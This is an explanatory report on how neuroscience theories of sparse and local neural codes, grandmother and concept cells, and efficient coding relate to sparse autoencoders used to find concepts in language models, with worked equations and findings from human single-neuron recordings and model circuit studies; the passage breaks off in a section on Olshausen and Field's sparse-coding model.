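# Neural coding theory and sparse autoencoders: what theories of the brain suggest about concepts in language models

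## What a neural code is, and what a sparse autoencoder does

Neural coding is the study of how the activity of nerve cells represents things in the world, such as an edge or a familiar face. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it takes one cell, a few cells or the pattern across a whole population to represent each one. Sparse autoencoders are small artificial networks that AI researchers use to look for concepts inside large language models. A concept here is any property of the input that a person could name, such as "French text" or "a particular actress". The quantity that a sparse autoencoder minimises derives from a model of the visual cortex that Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996, so the study of language models has inherited assumptions that neuroscientists made about the brain.

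### Spikes, firing rates and codes

Neurons (in this report, always biological nerve cells) signal mainly by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and look much the same whatever caused them. The information therefore has to lie in which neurons fire, how often, and when. In 1926, Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman hung weights from a muscle and found that heavier weights made the sensory nerve fire more often. The firing rate, the number of spikes per second, has been a standard measurement ever since. Exact timing also matters in some parts of the nervous system, but theories of sparse and dense coding mostly work with rates or, more simply, with units that are either on or off.

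To find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter records from it in a living animal while presenting a series of stimuli. The stimulus that produces the strongest response is called the neuron's preferred stimulus. Many neurons in primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, respond strongly only to a line, edge or grating in one small part of the visual field, and only within a narrow range of orientations and widths (Földiák, 2002, *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*). Some neurons in inferotemporal cortex, several stages later, prefer faces or hands. The preferred stimulus is only the best of those the experimenter had time to try. A neuron with a very rare preference may stay near its background rate throughout the session, so the experimenter moves on to another cell, which biases the record against highly selective neurons. Conversely, a neuron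 that responded to only one picture in the set might have responded to many others that the experimenter didn't show.

*Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) defines a code as the rule that determines which pattern of activity corresponds to each item. An item may be an object or the value of some quantity, and the same item produces the same or a similar pattern each time.

### Local, sparse and dense codes

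A population of 100 units, each on or off, can represent only 100 items if exactly one unit is on at a time. This is a local code, like a keyboard without Shift and Control keys, where each key stands for one character. If each item turns on exactly three units, there are (100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700 possible patterns. With ten units on, there are about 17 trillion. If any combination is allowed, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰, and most have about half the units on. This is a dense code, like the binary codes computers use for characters. A sparse code turns on a small fraction of the units for each item, more than a local code but far fewer than half, though no sharp boundary separates it from local or dense codes.

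Neuroscientists call the fraction of active units the activity ratio. Földiák rates the three kinds of code roughly as follows. The counts in the first two rows are for the 100 units above.

| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units on, out of 100 | 1 | 3 | about 50 |
| Available patterns | 100 | 161,700 | up to 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation to new items | none | good | good |
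| Tolerance of damage | none | high | very high |
| Items present at once | unlimited | several | one |

A dense code can represent far more items than a sparse or local one, but most of that capacity is useless to an animal. Földiák and Endres estimate that about 40 on/off neurons are enough to number all the moments of a lifetime. Dense codes work badly when two items appear together. Even in the sparse three-of-100 code, two items that share no unit turn on six units between them. Those six contain 20 different triples, so anything downstream could also read 18 false items, or "ghosts", besides the two real ones. If the code has assigned only 1,000 of its 161,700 patterns, chosen at random, the expected number of ghosts drops to about 0.1 and the two items can safely appear together. Two dense patterns together turn on around 75 units, which makes them practically impossible to separate.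 Local codes never have this problem, but because no two items overlap, nothing an animal learns about one carries over to another. This matters because an animal that discriminates finely will hardly ever meet exactly the same stimulus twice.

The codes differ just as much in how easily a downstream neuron can read them. It can learn to respond to a locally coded item in one trial by strengthening a single connection. To read a dense code, it may have to weigh the activity of the entire population, and a single layer of connections often can't compute the mapping it needs. With a sparse code, a single layer is much more likely to be enough. Sparser codes also save energy because they need fewer spikes.

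The activity ratio doesn't determine what the units mean. Assigning the 161,700 triples to items at random would give a code exactly as sparse as one in which each unit stood for a property such as "striped" or "four-legged". Földiák considers the question of what the units mean more important than sparseness. Randomly assigned triples show only whether an item is present, while meaningful units also show in what respect two items are alike and can represent a new item as a new combination of familiar properties. In such a code, a busy scene may activate many units even though each component of the scene has its own unit.

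### Activations and directions in a language model

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the activation has 2,304 numbers at layer 12, the layer on which *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports experiments. Activations are much easier to record than spikes, because anyone who has the model can read every number exactly, for as many texts as they like.

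The layers contain model neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function to it. Some model neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to a single concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a model neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) suggests that one cause is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than there are dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions that add together.

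A direction here is a fixed vector with as many entries as the activation, such as "a lot of the first number, a little less of the ninth, minus some of the fortieth". On this view, a concept is present to the extent that the activation contains a multiple of its vector. The activation for a token in a French contract is approximately a multiple of the "French" vector plus a multiple of the "legal language" vector, plus multiples of the vectors for any other concepts present. A monosemantic model neuron is the special case in which a concept's direction lies along one axis. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states it as three formal conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, any two directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few directions are present in any one activation.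 If these conditions hold, finding a model's concepts means working backwards from many activations to the directions that make them up.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of doing this. It takes an activation x, turns it into a longer vector z that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the activation from z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. Each entry of z is the value of one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. W has one row of weights for each latent. Multiplying that row by x gives a score for how well x matches the row, b shifts the score up or down, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is an atom, the direction for one latent, and together the atoms form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each atom by its latent's value, sums the results and adds a constant vector c. The dictionary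 is overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than x has entries.

Nobody tells the SAE what the concepts are. Training adjusts W, b, D and c so as to lower the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which is the total activity of the m latents multiplied by λ. Shu and colleagues point out that without this penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. However, training could halve the penalty without making the latents any sparser, by halving every latent and doubling the length of every atom, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that the usual remedy is to hold all atoms to length one.

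In a made-up example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three atoms: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for legal language and (−0.6, −0.8) for computer code. The rows of W are the atoms, every entry of b is −0.1, c is zero and λ is 0.2. A token from a French contract, with French at strength 2 and legal language at strength 1, has the activation x = (2, 1). The scores Wx are 2, 1 and −2. Adding b gives 1.9, 0.9 and −2.1, and ReLU turns the negative score into zero, so z = (1.9, 0.9, 0). The decoder returns x′ = (1.9, 0.9). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 × (1.9 + 0.9) = 0.56, and the loss is their sum, 0.58.

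The perfectly accurate code (2, 1, 0) would have had a higher loss, 0.60, all of it from the penalty. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the values slightly too small, a known bias of this penalty called shrinkage.

Three concepts fit into two numbers here because they seldom occur together. A token of computer code at strength 2 has the activation (−1.2, −1.6), and the same encoder returns (0, 0, 1.9), which is the right latent at nearly the right value. But when a token mixes French and computer code at strength 2 each, the activation is (0.8, −1.6). The encoder then returns 0.7 for each instead of 2, and the reconstruction is (0.28, −0.56), about a third of the original in size.

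Two widely used variants deal with shrinkage by changing how latents switch off. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores, sets the rest to zero and has no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled this design up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A JumpReLU SAE, introduced by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each latent its own threshold. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged, sets all others to zero, and penalizes the number of active latents instead of their size. The threshold helps when a latent's score is high if its concept is present and low, though not always negative, if the concept is absent. ReLU alone lets the low positive scores through as false alarms. A more negative b would remove them but would also lower the scores when the concept is present.

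Training yields numbered latents without names. To label one, a researcher collects texts on which its value is high and others on which it is low, and looks for what the high ones share. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how a language model can do this when there are too many latents to inspect by hand. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one latent responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which its value was above 5. No single model neuron matched it. Its atom had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of the 512 model neurons, and the model neuron whose activity followed the latent's most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The example shows that an SAE can find a concept that inspecting model neurons one at a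 time would miss. It is weak evidence of how good the typical latent is, because Bricken and colleagues chose this one for being easy to check.

The wider record is mixed. Peng and colleagues discuss two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods, such as logistic regression or a plain prompt, at detecting or steering towards a concept the researcher had named in advance. They think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority. SAEs are still in use, however, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

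An SAE can only represent concepts in the form that its equations allow. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of atoms, so each concept has to be a direction that adds to the others. The penalty favours codes with few active latents, and it applies to each latent separately, whatever else is active. Földiák and Endres note that a penalty of this form corresponds to a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data, under which the elements of the code are independent. TopK fixes the number of active latents. When *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) let that number vary from one activation to the next, some activations used a single latent and others more than 80. The encoder computes the code in one pass, whereas older methods solve for the best code for each input, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* warns that the result may be a worse code. The loss also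 treats each token separately, with no term for the tokens before or after it. Neuroscientists have argued over whether most of these assumptions hold for brains, and the same question applies to language models.

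## One neuron or many for each concept: the evidence from brains and models

### The grandmother cell and its rivals

The idea that a few very selective cells carry each concept has had several names. In the 1960s the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells high in the cortical hierarchy, which would respond to complex things such as a category of object. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that Jerome Lettvin reached a similar idea at almost the same time. Around 1969 he told it to his students at MIT as a joke about a neurosurgeon who removed several thousand "mother cells" from a patient obsessed with his mother, cured him, and moved on to "grandmother cells".

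In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perceptual psychology. He argued that only a small proportion of neurons are active at the upper levels of the sensory hierarchy, so each active neuron conveys a lot. He also speculated that the higher sensory centres are organised to represent the input completely with as few active neurons as possible. He called these neurons cardinal cells and expected a scene to activate a number of them together.

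Donald Hebb, by contrast, argued in 1949 that an idea corresponds to a cell assembly, a group of neurons that have become strongly connected by firing together, so that activity in some spreads to the rest. One neuron can belong to many assemblies. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart applied the same principle to artificial networks under the name distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items. They valued it because overlapping patterns let a network generalise to similar items.

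In the strict sense, a grandmother cell is the only cell for its concept, responds to that concept in every form, and has no other role. Neural codes can be compared by how many cells respond to each concept and how many concepts each cell responds to. For strict grandmother cells, both numbers are one. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, but each represented only one person. With this redundancy, the death of a single cell would not erase a person's concept of their grandmother, which is a common objection to the strict version. In a sparse code, both numbers are greater than one but are small fractions of the total number of cells and concepts. Finding a cell that responds to one person out of a hundred does not establish either number.

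### Cells that respond to a person and to the person's name

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Fine wires at the tips can pick up the spikes of nearby neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used such wires to record from the medial temporal lobe in eight patients. This region, on the inner side of the brain, includes the hippocampus and is central to forming lasting memories.

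In a morning session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and noted which ones made any cell respond. Later they showed three to eight versions of each picture that had made a cell respond, mixed with other pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to say whether it contained a human face.

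The researchers recorded 993 units, where a unit is either one neuron or a few neurons whose spikes they couldn't tell apart. Only 132 units responded to any picture, by a strict criterion (at least two spikes, and activity more than five standard deviations above background). On average, a responsive unit responded to 2.8% of the pictures. They called a unit invariant if its responses separated the pictures of one person or thing from all the others better than they separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets. Fifty-one units were invariant, 38 of them to a particular person.

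One neuron in a patient's hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, firing about five spikes. It barely fired for most of the other 80 pictures, and didn't respond to those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. A face and a written name share no visual features, so the response must depend on something the patient had learned. A third recording showed responses to the Sydney Opera House, its written name and a Baha'i temple that the patient had mistaken for it. This fits a unit tied to the patient's idea of the building, although the two buildings presumably also look alike, which could also explain the response to the temple.

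Only 8 of the 132 responsive units responded to both a person and the written name. Later researchers have found a higher proportion. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture in the set, of which 86 also responded to the matching written name. It uses the term "concept cells" only for these 86.

### How many cells respond to one person

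Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the grandmother-cell reading of their results. Some units responded to more than one person, and in half an hour with a patient the researchers could test only a tiny sample of what that patient could recognise. They also thought they would have been unlikely to find the right pictures so quickly if each cell responded to only one person or thing.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. They defined a cell's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise to which the cell responds. With U such things, a grandmother cell has a = 1/U and a cell in a fully distributed code has a = 1/2. If a cell responds to s out of S pictures, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

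f(a | s) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ(1 − a)ˢ′, with s′ = S − s,

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. The formula shows how little one cell can reveal. Suppose it responds to exactly one of 100 pictures. The most likely value of a is 1%, but there is still a 5% chance that a exceeds 4.6%. For someone who recognises 20,000 things, 1% means 200 and 4.6% means more than 900. A true grandmother cell whose picture happened to be in the set would give exactly the same result.

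Waydo and colleagues narrowed the range by pooling 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. They concluded that *a*, the fraction of neurons active for a typical picture, most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. They used 0.54% and assumed about a billion neurons in the medial temporal lobes of both hemispheres, which gives about 5 million active neurons for each picture. Even at the low value of 0.23%, the number would exceed 2 million. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. Zimmer (2009), a science journalist writing in *Discover*, reported a lower estimate by Quian Quiroga's group of about a million neurons for each image and a few dozen images for each neuron.

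A rough calculation also supports the argument from luck. If each cell responded to one thing out of 20,000, an average session in these data, with 42 units and 88 pictures, would yield about 0.2 responsive units. Waydo and colleagues found 7.9. Part of the excess must come from their choice of pictures, since they used celebrities and relatives whom the patients knew well, and part from units that combined several neurons, but it would take a very strong bias to account for a factor of forty.

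Their estimate has weaknesses, some of which they name. Neurons that stayed silent throughout are hard to detect, so the true sparseness could be lower. But some recorded cells may have had nothing to do with recognising objects, and leaving out half of the unresponsive ones raises the mean estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%. They also assume that all cells are equally selective. At 0.54%, their model predicts about 16 responsive units per session, each responding to 1.3 pictures on average. They observed half as many units, which responded to more pictures on average, and this suggests that selectivity varies a good deal from cell to cell.

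Millions of cells seem to respond to one person, unless the assumptions are badly wrong. The other number that defines a grandmother cell, how many things one cell responds to, is less certain because it depends on what the region does. Waydo and colleagues note that the cells might signal that something is recent or familiar. If so, they would cover only the things currently held in memory, perhaps a few hundred, and each cell might respond to only one or a few of them, as in Lettvin's redundant version.

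### What counts as a second meaning

In 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived the argument for grandmother cells. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, welcomed his attempt to connect psychological models with cell recordings but defended the sparse-coding interpretation. Much of the disagreement is about whether a cell that responds to a second stimulus also represents it. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which argues for grandmother cells, cites a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Defenders of grandmother cells see this as an Oprah Winfrey cell that a similar person partly activates, while proponents of sparse coding see it as a cell that helps represent both people.

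The evidence that a single neuron can respond to more than one concept is weaker than it first appears. Eight of the 51 invariant units reported in 2005 responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object, but six of those eight combined signals from several neurons, each of which could have responded to something different. Clearer cases tend to involve things that the patient associated with each other. The Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a neuron that responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the film *Airplane!*, and notes that a cell can start responding to a new item within hours if the experimenter pairs it with one the cell already responds to.

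A picture can also remind someone of a person it doesn't show. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) reports on 61 concept neurons recorded while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of them responded, after a delay, to a picture of something else, but only when the task required a comparison with the neuron's preferred concept. Their firing followed the patient's attention to the concept. Defenders of grandmother cells can use this to explain some of the other double responses, because the patient who saw Leslie Nielsen may have thought of aeroplanes. This explanation is harder to apply to a cell that responds to several unrelated stimuli, and recent recordings during speech seem to include such cells.

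### Neurons and word meanings

*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people, who each listened to about 130 sentences while awake during brain surgery. The researchers grouped the words by meaning into nine domains, such as food, animals and actions, and found that 48 of 287 neurons responded selectively to at least one domain. In the first ten participants, 16 of the 19 selective neurons responded to a single domain and three responded to two.

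This selectivity is much coarser than that of a cell for Halle Berry. On a scale from 0 (equal responses to all domains) to 1 (responses to one domain only), those 19 neurons averaged 0.32, so a "food" neuron responded more to food words but also responded to others. A decoder using the selective neurons of all 13 participants identified a word's domain 36% of the time, against 11% by chance. The responses also depended on the sentence, and selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 when participants heard the same words in scrambled order, in the nine neurons that the researchers could compare. Words that sound identical, like "sun" and "son", produced a larger difference in firing than words with different sounds and related meanings, so the neurons were responding to something close to meaning.

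*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026), a preprint, reports on 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of radio stories. Single neurons responded to several unrelated words. The researchers sorted the neurons' response patterns into 13 groups and compared the meanings of the words that most strongly activated each group. The words were more alike than expected by chance in only one group, less alike in four, and no different from chance in eight. The neurons also responded to many more words than simulated concept cells did, and carried more information about each word. Yan and Hayden conclude that hippocampal neurons are polysemantic and that this supports the idea of superposition in the brain.

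This evidence calls for some caution, because part of it comes from the neurons' predicted responses to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard during the recordings. The researchers also located the separate peaks in each neuron's preferences on a two-dimensional map of meaning, and flattening a space with hundreds of dimensions can split one region into several. However, they got the same results when they repeated the analysis with a different model of the responses, one that favours sparse solutions. The resemblance to language models is also not wholly independent evidence. *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference presentation from the same group, began from the hypothesis that the brain represents meaning as language models do, and Yan and Hayden measure distances between meanings with GPT-2,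 itself a language model.

The findings of 2005 and 2026 are less contradictory than they look. Quian Quiroga and colleagues searched for pictures that produced very strong responses, and found none for 861 of their 993 units. Yan and Hayden analysed weaker responses to words in running speech, across a broad sample of neurons. A region could contain a minority of highly selective cells among many broadly responsive ones, and a cell that fires strongly only for Halle Berry might still show small, reliable differences between other words. Checking this would require giving the same cells both tests. Larger sets of pictures also help. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* describes recordings from 1,237 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus with 500 pictures of objects from 50 categories. But even if a cell responded to none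 of the 500, the formula above would only let us conclude with 95% probability that it responds to at most 0.6% of what the patient knows, or about 120 things out of 20,000.

### Model neurons in CLIP and in language models

Artificial networks can contain units much like the Halle Berry neuron. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One neuron in a late layer of the part that processes images responded to photographs of spiders, to an image of the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Others responded to particular celebrities, in photographs and in writing. Another responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and drawing dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. This tied a single unit's response to an error by the whole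 model, which nobody has done for a concept cell.

In language models, the polysemantic neurons seemed the more important finding, and much of the later work on SAEs assumed that single model neurons are the wrong units to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that view by searching Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of units that suffice for a particular behaviour. One behaviour was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents".

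To evaluate a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. If m is the strength of this preference, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact).

If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit alone gives 3.6, and averaging everything gives 0, then faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest intact. The same fraction, which they call completeness, should be close to 0, because otherwise the model can produce the preference at least partly without the circuit.

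A circuit of about 200 model neurons was enough to bring faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0, averaged over four types of sentence. (A neuron that matters at two words counts twice.) The model has roughly 459,000 neurons. Circuits made of SAE latents were about equally small.

Arora and colleagues identify two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured latents. The first is which numbers were counted as neurons. Model neurons belong to a part of each layer called the MLP, which applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and then multiplies the results by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier work on circuits used the numbers in that output as its "neurons", although the matrix had mixed the model neurons together. Circuits made from these mixed numbers were about a hundred times larger than circuits made from the model neurons themselves. The second reason is that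 researchers used a noisy approximation to score each unit's importance. The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given input.

They then asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important model neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of some other state. All the groups except "state" had the expected effect on the answer. In most of the 50 questions about capitals, changing a single model neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. However, the 23 are a hand-picked minority, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit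 still has too many model neurons for a person to interpret easily.

These results weaken the argument that a model spreads each computation over too many neurons for individual neurons to be useful units of analysis. They don't address the objection that each neuron does too many things. Circuit size corresponds to the number of cells per concept, and a model neuron that helps with plural verbs could also respond to Korean text. A circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons is therefore sparse, but its neurons are not grandmother cells. The results are also limited to agreement, a simple grammatical property, in test sentences that followed fixed templates.

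The case for latents is nevertheless weaker than it was. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and Arora and colleagues point out that one concept may split across several latents, or a specific latent may take over some of the cases that a general one should cover. They recommend comparing any new kind of dictionary with the MLP's model neurons. This comparison is only possible inside the MLP, because the activations that pass from layer to layer have no model neurons of their own. Researchers trying to find concepts in those activations still have to look for directions.

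### How far a latent resembles a concept cell

An SAE latent resembles a concept cell in that both seem to respond to one nameable thing. Concept cells are so named because they respond to very different forms of that thing, such as a face and a written name. A latent in a model that reads only text can't show that kind of invariance, but it can respond to a concept in several languages or wordings. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to photographs of it. By contrast, the Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied depends on the script and not on what the text is about. Model neurons vary in the same way. In the Dallas circuit, one neuron for "capital" responded only in English and another responded across languages. Invariance therefore has to be tested for each unit, because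 a label like "capital" doesn't guarantee it.

Waydo and colleagues had to rely on probabilistic arguments because they could test too few stimuli. This problem hardly exists for models, since a researcher can count how often a latent is active across millions of texts. The remaining difficulty is interpreting the weak responses. Almost a fifth of the tokens that activated Bricken and colleagues' latent were not Arabic, and most of those activated it only weakly. These responses could be noise or a second meaning. The responses to Oprah Winfrey and Whoopi Goldberg raised the same question, but models provide much better data for studying it. A label based only on the texts with the highest values would miss the weak responses, much as a search for a neuron's preferred stimulus does.

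The analogy is weakest on causal evidence. Recordings show when a concept cell fires, but not what would happen if it didn't. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images, so the cells probably serve memory more than recognition. In a model, a researcher can change one unit and watch the output, as Arora and colleagues did. But a latent is part of the SAE, not the model, which computes the same way whether or not anyone has trained an SAE on it. To test a latent, the researcher adds a multiple of its atom to the activation. If the output changes as expected, the test shows that the direction affects the output, but not that the model has a unit for the concept.

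A latent's direction usually involves many model neurons, as the Arabic latent's does, so a latent is more like one of Hebb's assemblies than a single cell. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* also describes concept cells as members of assemblies, in which a picture or a name activates some of the cells for a person, and these activate the others. The latents of a standard SAE have no connections through which they could activate each other.

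## Efficient coding and the sparse-coding model of visual cortex

### From fewer signals to fewer active neurons

Recordings from the medial temporal lobe suggest that few cells respond to any one picture, but they don't explain why a brain would work that way. The oldest explanation comes from research on the senses. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what the relays between a sense organ and the cortex are for. They might detect a few key stimuli, such as the small moving objects that a frog snaps at, or let other parts of the brain control what gets through. Barlow focused mainly on a third possibility, that relays recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. This idea is now called the efficient coding hypothesis.

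He took these terms from Claude Shannon's information theory. A message with probability P carries −log P of information, so rare messages carry more than common ones. If messages carry H on average and last T seconds on average, and the channel could carry at most C per second, then

redundancy = 1 − H / (C · T),

which is the fraction of the channel's capacity that the messages leave unused.

Barlow illustrated the idea with a relay that has two input nerve fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose (the percentages are invented) that both inputs are silent in 90% of short intervals, A fires alone in 5%, both fire in 4% and B fires alone in 1%. The inputs then carry an average of 0.14 impulses per interval. The relay can use fewer impulses by representing the most common input pattern with silence and the rarest, B alone, with an impulse in both X and Y. If A alone triggers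 only X, and A and B together trigger only Y, the outputs carry an average of 0.11 impulses per interval. No information is lost, because each input pattern still has its own output pattern. X now fires whenever A and B differ, so reducing the number of impulses has produced a unit that responds to a relation between the inputs.

Barlow also noticed that the sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, and that a larger channel can carry the same information with fewer impulses. To distinguish 1,024 equally likely items, ten on/off neurons need five impulses on average, whereas 1,024 neurons need only one. He speculated that at the highest level, a single impulse in one of a million neurons might represent everything an animal senses at that moment. If the whole population produced ten impulses a second, each neuron would fire about once a day.

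Forty years later, Barlow (2001) concluded in *Redundancy reduction revisited* that he had been wrong to emphasise compression and economy in the number of neurons. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, but primary visual cortex (V1) alone probably has a billion neurons. This expansion adds capacity without adding information, so redundancy must increase.

Compression would also make learning harder. To discover that a sound predicts food, an animal needs to estimate how often the sound occurs. In a compressed code, the neurons that respond to the sound also respond to many other inputs, which makes the estimate unreliable. In the simpler of two models that Barlow developed with Tony Gardner-Medwin, reliably counting how often each of R different inputs occurs requires about R neurons, although log₂R would be enough to tell the inputs apart. For 1,024 inputs, that means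 about 1,024 neurons instead of ten.

Barlow still thought that few neurons should be active at once. This was partly a change of emphasis, since he had already discussed economy of impulses in the 1961 paper, but he now gave a different reason. If each neuron fires rarely and independently of the others, the redundancy remains in an obvious form, as the neurons' unequal firing frequencies. The probability that any set of neurons fires together is then the product of their separate probabilities. Two neurons that fire 1% and 2% of the time should fire together 0.02% of the time, and an animal can notice if they start to do so more often.

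### What spikes cost

Energy provides a separate argument for the same kind of code. William Levy and Robert Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, proposed that brains should maximise information per unit of energy, not information per neuron. Suppose that an active neuron uses r times as much energy as a silent one and that a fraction p of the neurons is active. The quantity to maximise is

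H(p) / (1 + (r − 1)p),

where H(p) is the information that one on/off neuron can carry. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = (1 − p)ʳ. If activity costs nothing extra (r = 1), the best fraction is one half, which is a dense code. At r = 10 it is about 16%, and at r = 100 about 3%. In the last case each neuron carries only a fifth as much information as in a dense code, but the population carries about two and a half times as much for the same energy.

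In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin (2001) used anatomical and physiological data from rodents to estimate how much energy signalling uses. They attributed 47% of this energy to spikes, 34% to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving neurons, and 13% to maintaining the resting voltage. They predicted codes in which at most 15% of neurons are active at the same time. Peter Lennie (2003) made a similar calculation for the human cortex in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* and estimated that possibly fewer than 1% of neurons could be substantially active at once.

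The gap between 15% and 1% shows how much these figures depend on the species and on what counts as active. Both are calculated from the energy available to the brain, not from counts of active neurons. The figures make a dense code across the whole cortex implausible, but they don't determine which neurons should be active or what each should represent.

### Learning a dictionary from photographs

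To explain what individual neurons respond to, the theory has to consider the structure of natural scenes. Simple cells in V1 respond roughly linearly to light and dark. Their receptive fields, the patterns of light and dark that drive them, are localised (confined to a small region), oriented, and bandpass (responsive to detail of a particular coarseness). Researchers had tried to derive these properties from photographs with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. But the resulting patterns spread over the whole image, and most resembled no known receptive field.

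This method fails because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, showed what these correlations miss with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated new images that matched the picture's statistics for all pairs of pixels within a radius of eight pixels, but the new images had no lines. When they matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 pixel blocks instead, the lines reappeared.

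Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, also published in 1996, proposed that any natural image can be built from a few elements of a large set. In the notation used for SAEs, the model is

x = Dz + noise,

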